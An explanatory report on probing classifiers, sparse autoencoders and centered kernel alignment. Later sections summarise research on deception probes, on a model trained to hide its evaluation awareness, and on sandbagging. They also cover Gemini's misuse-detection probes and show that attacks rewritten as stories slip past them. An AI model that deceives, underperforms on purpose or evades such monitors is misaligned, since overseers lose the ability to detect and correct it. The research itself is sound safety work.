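# Sparse autoencoders, probing classifiers and centered kernel alignment: what they show about trained neural networks and where they mislead

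## What does it mean to analyse a neural network after training?

Probing classifiers, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are three tools for studying what a neural network has learned. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by correcting the network's errors on example after example. The people who train a network choose its structure and its examples, but they do not write the procedure it learns, and reading that procedure directly from billions of weights is impractical. Much of the research on how networks work internally therefore studies the intermediate numbers that a trained network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. All three tools analyse these intermediate numbers.

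### From one input to a matrix

A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, so only the activations change with the input and carry information about it.

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, set out step by step. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting list of numbers. Every layer then makes two additions to each token's list. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The other comes from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, which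 works on each token separately:

activations after a layer = activations before it + attention output + perceptron output

Each layer only adds to the numbers already in the list, so the list stays the same length. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) uses two small models from the Qwen2.5 family. The list has 896 numbers per token in the model with 0.5 billion weights and 2,048 in the one with 3 billion.

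A text of twenty tokens produces twenty lists at every layer, so a researcher has to decide what counts as one observation. Khan and colleagues averaged the lists over all the tokens of a text. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, kept only the list at the final token, the only position in a left-to-right model where attention can draw on the whole text. A researcher can also treat each token's list as a separate observation.

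Whatever the choice, each observation becomes a row of p numbers, and n observations form an n-by-p matrix. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) start from this matrix in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Each row holds everything the layer computed for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs. In this report, "representation" means such a matrix. It belongs to one layer and one set of inputs, so a network has a separate representation for each combination of layer and dataset.

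### How a property can lie along a direction

Suppose a layer has just three activations, and someone runs four sentences from film reviews through it. The numbers below are invented.

| Sentence | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film." | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| "I would happily watch it again." | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| "Two hours I will not get back." | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
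| "The plot is a mess." | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The three activations in each row are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. No single activation separates praise from complaint. The first, for example, is higher for the third sentence than for the second. But the two sentences of praise average (3, 2.5, 2.5) and the two complaints average (1, 1.5, 0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 1, 2), an arrow pointing from the typical complaint to the typical piece of praise. Dividing this arrow by its length, 3, gives an arrow of length one, v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

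A sentence's distance along the arrow is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. This sum is called the dot product, or projection. For the first sentence it is (5 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 3 = 5. The other three sentences score 4, 2 and 1, so any cut-off between 2 and 4 sorts the reviews correctly. In this toy layer, sentiment lies along the direction v, even though no single neuron represents it.

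Real models behave somewhat like this. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that across a range of models one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. The general idea is known as the linear representation hypothesis, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives language identity, truthfulness and political ideology as further candidates. The word "linear" covers several claims at once, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates. A simple classifier can read the concept off the activations. Moving the activations along the direction changes what the model outputs. And a whole list of activations is a sum of such directions, each present to some degree. (There may be more of these directions than the layer has dimensions, an idea called superposition.)

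Each of those claims could be true without the others, and none has to be true for every concept. Barez and colleagues cite cases where a concept lies on a curved surface, or where features interact in ways that adding them together doesn't capture. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

### Working on a frozen model

Post-hoc analysis studies a model after its training is finished and leaves its weights unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which instead presents models with explanations designed in from the start, describes post-hoc methods as working on an already trained model "without modifying its training in any way".

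Some post-hoc tools, including probing classifiers and sparse autoencoders, are themselves small models that have to be trained. A researcher runs inputs through the large model, stores the activations and trains the small model on them. The large model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed. Freezing is convenient, and it also keeps the activations from changing while the researcher tries to describe them. CKA involves no training because it is a formula applied to two matrices of stored activations.

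### Presence, use and similarity

A researcher might want to establish any of three things about a matrix of activations, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Information about a property is *present* in a representation if someone can predict the property from the activations. Khan and colleagues tested this for sentiment. They used a separate set of labelled texts to compute directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear. They then represented each of more than 30,000 tweets by its positions along these eight directions, and trained a simple classifier on most of the tweets to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. The classifier was right for 88.66% of new tweets with the smaller of the two models and 90.70% with the larger. With random directions, it was right for 53% and 54%, barely better than guessing. A tweet's positions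 along the emotion directions therefore contain a good deal of information about its sentiment.

The model *uses* the information if removing or altering it changes the output. Information can be present without being used, because later layers may never draw on it. Barez and colleagues mention that such information can be left over from earlier processing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an example from trials in which a language model picked the wrong answer from roughly fifty candidates. A classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations from those trials recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance.

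Mismatches also occur in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines an image model that counts objects. Replacing certain activations in the model's middle layers flipped its answer, even though classifiers could recover little about the count from those activations.

A *similarity* claim compares two representations. They are similar if inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. The rows of the two matrices must match because they represent the same inputs, but the columns need not, so a layer of 896 activations can be compared with a layer of 2,048. A similarity claim doesn't identify any property that the representations encode or describe their effect on the network's output. For example, shuffling the columns of a representation leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so the shuffled version is perfectly similar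 to the original by the measure Kornblith and colleagues use. But if the shuffled version were fed to the network's next layer, the output would probably be garbage, because that layer's weights were trained on the original order.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

| Tool | Question | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing classifier | Is a chosen property readable from these activations? | One representation, with a label for every input | An accuracy on inputs kept out of the fitting |
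| Sparse autoencoder | Which recurring parts make up these activations? | A large sample of activations, without labels | A dictionary of directions, and the few that are active for each input |
| Centered kernel alignment | Do two representations place the same inputs in a similar arrangement? | Two representations of the same inputs | One number between 0 and 1 |

To use a probing classifier, or probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance and supplies examples labelled for it. Khan and colleagues trained their probes on 24,942 labelled tweets, used another 1,131 to choose a setting, and measured accuracy on 6,347 others. The results cover only the labelled property, so if nobody labelled the tweets for sarcasm, they provide no information about sarcasm.

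A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary and rebuilds each row of activations as a sum of a few of its entries, without being given a list of properties to look for. Barez and colleagues cite work that extracted millions of entries from a single model. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction and, for any given input, a strength that is usually zero. The latents have no labels, so someone still has to examine the inputs that activate a latent and work out what they have in common.

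CKA returns the least of the three methods, a single score for how similar two sets of activations are. A score of 1 means their arrangements match perfectly up to rotation and overall scale. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) defines CKA for the activations of any two neural networks, and it can also compare two layers of one network.

### Ablation and steering

None of the three tools intervenes in the model's computation or records what happens to its output. To find out whether a model uses something, a researcher has to keep the weights fixed, change the activations partway through the network, run the remaining layers and check the output.

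Ablation removes a direction. For activations h and a direction v of length one, it replaces h with

h − (h · v) v

where h · v is the position along v worked out above. For the first review that position is 5, and subtracting 5 times v from (5, 3, 1) leaves roughly (1.67, 1.33, −2.33), which lies at 0 along the direction. After ablation all four reviews sit at 0, so this direction no longer distinguishes praise from complaint, while everything at right angles to it is untouched. If the model then classifies reviews less well, its answers depended on what was there. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that ablating the sentiment direction cost 76% of the accuracy above chance on a standard set of film reviews. On a two-way task, a loss of that size would take a model from 90% correct to about 60%.

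A drop in accuracy needs a comparison, because any damage to the activations might lower accuracy. Khan and colleagues removed the whole space spanned by their emotion directions, which has at most seven dimensions, and had the models label tweets. Accuracy fell from 87.17% to 77.83% in the smaller model and from 87.50% to 77.83% in the larger. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But the emotion removal was also a larger change. In the smaller model it altered 4.66% of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.77% for the random removal. When the experimenters scaled the emotion removal down to the same size, it still lowered accuracy more than the random removal did, by 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, too small to rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.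 The scaled-down test is strict, because it leaves most of the emotion component in place.

A model may still use information even if ablating it changes nothing, because a second copy can survive elsewhere. Khan and colleagues edited one layer, so later layers could rebuild the missing part from what remained. Radwan subtracted a positive–negative direction at every layer and token, which makes rebuilding along that direction much harder.

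Unlike ablation, steering adds a direction to the activations. It replaces h with h + αv, where the researcher sets the strength α. The fourth review, "The plot is a mess", has activations (0, 3, 0). Adding 3v changes them to (2, 4, 2) and moves the review from 1 to 4 along v, level with "I would happily watch it again". If the model's output depends on sentiment along v, the model should now be more likely to call the review positive.

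Khan and colleagues measured that lean as the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative". They computed one direction from the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, after removing variation common to neutral text, and steered with a change of 5% of the activations' length. In the larger model, on tweets, this shifted the measure by 1.214 on average, enough to multiply the odds of "positive" by a little over three. The most effective of fifty random directions shifted it by 0.590. Without the removal step, the emotion direction shifted it by 0.276, less than the best random direction, so the test's success can depend on exactly how the direction is computed.

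Khan and colleagues take the steering result as evidence that the output is sensitive to the direction, but they do not claim that the model normally relies on it. Steering can push activations to values that ordinary text seldom produces. Ablation is closer to a test of reliance, since it removes only the activation that the input produced along that direction.

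## What does a probing classifier measure?

A probe tests whether information about a chosen property is present in a model's activations, whether or not the model uses it.

### Fitting a probe

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a property, such as whether a film review is positive.
2. Collect inputs, label each one, and divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Run the inputs through the frozen model and store one layer's activations, as one row of numbers per input.
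4. Fit a classifier that predicts the training labels from those rows.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test set, which played no part in the fitting.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at other layers.

The validation set is for choices such as which layer to report. Choosing the layer with the best test score biases that score upward. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer without the test inputs in each of 50 random splits of the data. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, so the choice of layer depended on the split.

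The usual classifier in step 4 is logistic regression. It has one weight for each activation, collected in a list w, and an offset b. For activations h it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that the input has the property. If the label y is 1 for inputs with the property and 0 for the rest, the loss on one input is

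loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is highest for confident wrong answers. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b to minimize the average loss over the training set.

The four invented film reviews in the previous section were at positions 5, 4, 2 and 1 along the direction v. With w = v and b = −3, their probabilities of being positive are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, and the average loss is 0.22. Doubling both w and b keeps the cut-off at position 3 but lowers the loss to 0.07. Each further doubling would lower it again, so researchers usually add a penalty on the size of w. A layer with thousands of activations also gives the classifier thousands of weights to adjust. With only a few hundred training examples, the classifier can nearly always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training set is almost worthless as evidence.

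The difference-of-means probe is simpler than logistic regression because it doesn't optimize any weights. It averages the activations for the positive examples and for the negative examples, then scores a new input by how far its activations lie along the direction from the negative average to the positive one. Unlike logistic regression, it ignores how much activations vary within each group, so it can't give less weight to an activation that varies widely for unrelated reasons. But it is less likely to overfit a small training set.

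### From thermometers to syntax trees

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last block.

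These figures depend on the form that information takes in each layer. A layer works only from the output of earlier layers, so it cannot add information about the photograph. Over its layers, though, ResNet-50 turns information that is hard to extract into information that a linear probe can pick out with a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion beside the raw computer code of the image file. The code holds everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly find the lion in it.

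Layers can make a probe more accurate even if they haven't been trained. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline, such as its score on the same network before training or on a control task with arbitrary labels.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, applied the idea to grammar. A parse tree links the words of a sentence according to their grammatical relations. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" and "was" are one link apart, while "store" and "was" are four links apart despite standing side by side. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree. For words i and j, the predicted number of links is

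‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

They fitted B on sentences that people had already parsed. For each new sentence, they linked all the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and compared it with the true tree. For layer 15 of the larger version of BERT, an early transformer language model, 82.5% of the links were correct. Linking each word to the next one got 48.9%, and the same kind of probe on a network with an untrained, random layer got 59.8%. The activations had 1,024 dimensions, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 did not improve the results further.

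An average like 82.5% can hide large differences between grammatical relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each relation separately in five models. Fixed phrases and passive auxiliaries scored near the top, while links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", scored poorly. Accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance between the linked words. The probe recovers much of English syntax but does best on relations that tend to be short and predictable.

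### Locating a property by layer

Plotting a probe's score against depth shows where a property becomes readable. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) does this for speech in Google's gemma-4-12B. Loudness was most readable at layer 5, where a linear probe predicted 94% of its variation. Voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating) was most readable at layer 7, and the identity of individual speech sounds and the starts of words were most readable at layer 11. For word starts, the probe's macro-F1 score was 0.76, against 0.47 for always guessing the more common answer. Macro-F1 combines false alarms and misses and gives each class equal weight. By the final layer, the score for speech sounds was only slightly above that of a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

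This order makes sense, since simple properties of the sound appear before units of language. But the layer where a probe's accuracy peaks is often a poor guide to where a property is located. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used probes on Llama-3.2-3B to distinguish texts with wording associated with men from texts with wording associated with women. Accuracy was at chance on the model's input vectors, reached 96.2% after one layer and peaked at 98.8% at layer 5, then stayed above 96% through layer 28. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies layer 63 of 81 as the best place in Llama-3.3-70B to read which ethical framework the model is applying, but 26 layers were almost equally good. For results like these, the first layer with high accuracy and the width of the plateau are more informative than the exact layer of the peak.

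### What a high or low score supports

A high score on new inputs supports only the claim that a classifier of this type can predict the property from this layer, on inputs like those in the test. Hewitt's explanatory post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, similarly notes that people want to know whether a model has learned something, but a probe shows only whether the model encodes it "in a manner extractable by my probe". The classifier may also be relying on something else that correlates with the property in the data.

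A low score supports an even weaker conclusion, that this attempt, with this type of classifier and these training examples, didn't produce a good predictor. The information may be present at another token or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or the fitting may have gone wrong. In the moral-reasoning experiments, the probes' error rose sharply on 23 late layers of Qwen2.5-72B, in one case to more than 80 times its best value. The researchers attributed this to unstable fitting and left those layers out of their conclusions.

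Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report a low score that needs similar care. They trained a model to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then checked whether ten linear probes could predict the symbol before it appeared, using the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The best probe, a difference-of-means direction, had a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Its AUC was 0.794 on ordinary user chats and 0.512 on a benchmark designed for the purpose.

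That result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use these probes as detectors, but it doesn't show that the information was missing. Donnelly and colleagues fitted all ten probes on the original model, using other labels, because a real monitor would not have the § to learn from. A probe fitted directly to the § might have done much better.

### Probes for deception

Deception is hard to label because nobody can look up whether a model meant to mislead. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model process simple factual statements under an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two conditions apart. The probe's AUC was above 0.96 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming, but it also flagged some completely honest answers as deceptive.

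Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, repeated the recipe on Gemma 2 9B with about 200 facts. Each fact appeared under both instructions, so the probe could not infer the label from the answer's wording. They dropped the last five tokens of each answer to keep the probe from simply learning whether the statement was true. They then averaged the layer 20 activations over the remaining tokens and fitted a logistic regression.

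Over ten sets of more realistic deception, the average AUC was only 0.689. On the deliberate-underperformance set it was 0.518, barely above guessing. On one set of lies told under pressure it was 0.374, which means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Yet when the team trained probes on examples from each set itself, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So for nearly all the sets a linear classifier could separate lies from honest answers, and the original probe had simply learned the wrong direction for them. (Those near-perfect scores may partly reflect quirks of each dataset.)

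Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the choice of layer for 2.7% and the set of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. I read this more cautiously, because each training example is labeled by the instruction the model was given, so the probe can learn anything that differs between the two instructions, including whether the model is playing a role. This reading fits one of their own examples, in which a model told to protect Boeing's reputation gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX and the standard probe flagged it as deceptive.

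More varied training data can make probes more reliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUC above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added examples in several styles to the training set, the average AUC on styles not in that set was about 0.98, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. This result doesn't show that the same probes would also detect a new kind of lie.

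### Probes as monitors in Gemini

Probes are practical for companies. A model computes its activations anyway, so scoring them takes very little extra compute, while having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost. Probes can also work with a few hundred labelled examples. Engineers can measure a probe's false alarm and miss rates on a test set, then lower one rate, while raising the other, by moving the threshold on p.

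Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts to Gemini can run to about a million tokens, and a probe has to turn all their activations into one score. The simplest way is to average w · h over the tokens. But a 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt then makes up one part in 18,000 of the average. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others:

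score = Σ_j a_j (u · h_j), where a_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

Fitting the probe sets both q, which controls how much each token counts, and u, which scores its content. DeepMind's version first passes each token's activations through a small multi-layer perceptron, then adds up several such scores. The perceptron lets the probe detect nonlinear combinations such as "one of these two signals, but not both", which no single direction separates. This is useful for monitoring, but it makes it harder to tell what the model has learned because, as *Where meaning lives* (2026) notes, a flexible probe can reconstruct information that the activations don't explicitly encode.

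The team trained the probes in the table only on short prompts. The "rolling" probe takes an attention-weighted average over each ten-token window and keeps the highest.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
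| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The linear probe performs slightly worse than the others on short prompts and misses nearly everything on very long ones. Adding long prompts to an attention probe's training data reduced its miss rate on them to 1.34%, but training took 22 times as much compute. The rolling probe achieved most of the same improvement by using a different formula.

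The rolling probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also tried using the probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

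A false-alarm rate of 0.7% still means 7,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. An attacker can also choose the input. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the rolling probe missed 42% of them, about five times its miss rate on the plain versions.

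## When does a probe mislead?

A probe's accuracy depends on the model's activations, but also on the probe itself, its training data and the quirks of the test set. Researchers identified most of the resulting errors between 2019 and 2022, in language models such as ELMo and BERT (both from 2018), which are much smaller than today's. The same errors can occur with any model, but their size varies, and newer experiments have found at least one well-known effect to be considerably smaller than first reported.

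### Probes that memorize

If a probe correctly labels 97% of words by part of speech (noun, verb and so on), the language model may have computed each word's grammatical role. But the activations may instead only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "walk" is a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this second case to explain how probes can mislead.

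Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. This control task has no grammar in it. A probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

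and measured it for several probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags, and it can learn nearly any tags. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a large hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but mostly not the usual precaution at the time, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training.

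Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was right for 97.2% of words on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but it had the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo learned from context.

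A control task must assign its random labels to something that recurs, such as a word. If every input had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new inputs, so every probe would look selective. Barez and colleagues, who recommend control tasks for AI safety work, describe them more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs.

Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because the control score partly reflects how easily a probe can read word identity from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that turns the probing task into a prompt for the language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This gap, its selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had favoured the method. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks, that a representation can't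 encode a random labelling.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits when p is 0.99.

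Bob doesn't have a trained probe to begin with, so the cost of the probe must count too. In the version called the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block. Then they retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

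where t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks. With 45 tags, each label in the first block costs about 5.5 bits. If the tags follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe picks it up early and the remaining labels cost very little. Random tags stay expensive, since a probe can't predict a word's tag before it has seen that word.

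Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large probe that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

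On the input vectors, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but their code is much longer. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and code length never did. Another version of the method counts the probe's weights directly in the code length and prunes unneeded units. On the network's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

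Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% for a random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that restricting probes is a mistake, and that the usual aim of probing doesn't make much sense either. If probing measures how much information a representation R holds about a property T, then the natural quantity is mutual information:

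I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before we look at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after we do. S is the input sentence.

1. The model computes R from S by a fixed procedure. Processing can't add information, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could reconstruct S from R.
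3. Reconstruction is processing too, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

BERT's activations must therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does. An untrained network that gives different sentences different activations would contain just as much, so a perfect probe measures a property of the language rather than of the network.

The same reasoning favours large probes. An imperfect probe always underestimates the mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity because it penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. Control tasks are also unrealistic because they give a word the same label in every sentence, while "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

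The argument is valid, but it depends on a perfect probe with unlimited data. It also leaves out the form of the information. Most people who use probes care about that form because the model's later layers have only limited computation to extract the information.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But for Turkish, their probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. They attribute the results that contradict the theory to limited training data, and they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

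*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures how much information a learner with given starting beliefs and a given amount of data could extract. Under this definition, processing can help the learner, as it does in practice. The amount can be negative, because with very few examples a probe overfits BERT's many dimensions and predicts worse than it would from the tag frequencies alone. As the data grow without limit, the measure approaches the ordinary mutual information if the probe family is flexible enough. Otherwise, it approaches the most information that family can extract.

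A probing result depends on the type of probe and the amount of data. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends treating accuracy and probe complexity as a trade-off, because a researcher could game either measure alone.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode information their task doesn't require. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either an ordinary mixture of sentences or a set of the same size entirely in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. They then fitted probes for tense on separate sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing.

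Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy dropped to around 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense had been useful in training. Another experiment used an artificial task about the first letters of two strings, with the letter "c" inserted at random into half of the strings. Probes could tell which strings contained the "c", though it was irrelevant to the task. They were less accurate on networks with fewer activations, which suggests that large modern models have plenty of room for irrelevant information.

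In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's activations and checked how the output changed. They fitted a linear classifier for the property, projected its directions out of the activations, and fitted another classifier to what remained, repeating this until no classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted the word at each position from the edited activations. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time because the word was in its input.

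| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
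| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can detect phrase boundaries well, but in one set-up, removing information about them did BERT no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, though six is a very small sample. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, as it does in training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

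The most dramatic result in the table, for grammatical relations, is also the least trustworthy. To erase these relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of a layer's 768 dimensions, leaving only 30. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six tests. With the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three.

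They then tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other examples to the average of the examples with that label, which meant removing 41 directions for grammatical relations. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a property, accuracy fell to 86.8%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the drop is 15 or 7 points, depending on the method, rather than the original 87.

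Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the edited model and retrained its output stage. This should restore accuracy if the edit removed only the target property. Accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after the original method, which had evidently removed other information as well.

### Probes that read a correlated property

Removal methods like these rely on a classifier or an average to find the right direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier can find the wrong one even in ideal conditions. Their example concerns profession and gender, and invented numbers make it easy to follow. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for profession and one for gender, and four people's texts produce these values:

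| Person | Profession activation | Gender activation |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 1 | 1 |
| Man B | −1 | −1 |
| Woman C | −1 | 3 |
| Man D | 1 | −3 |

The sign of the gender activation is enough to separate the women from the men. Profession alone can't separate them, because each profession has one woman and one man. Yet a probe trained for the widest margin (the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest example) will use both. Using only gender would put A and B at a distance of 1 from the boundary, while giving gender and profession equal weight puts all four people at a distance of about 1.41. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution if it trains long enough on separable data.

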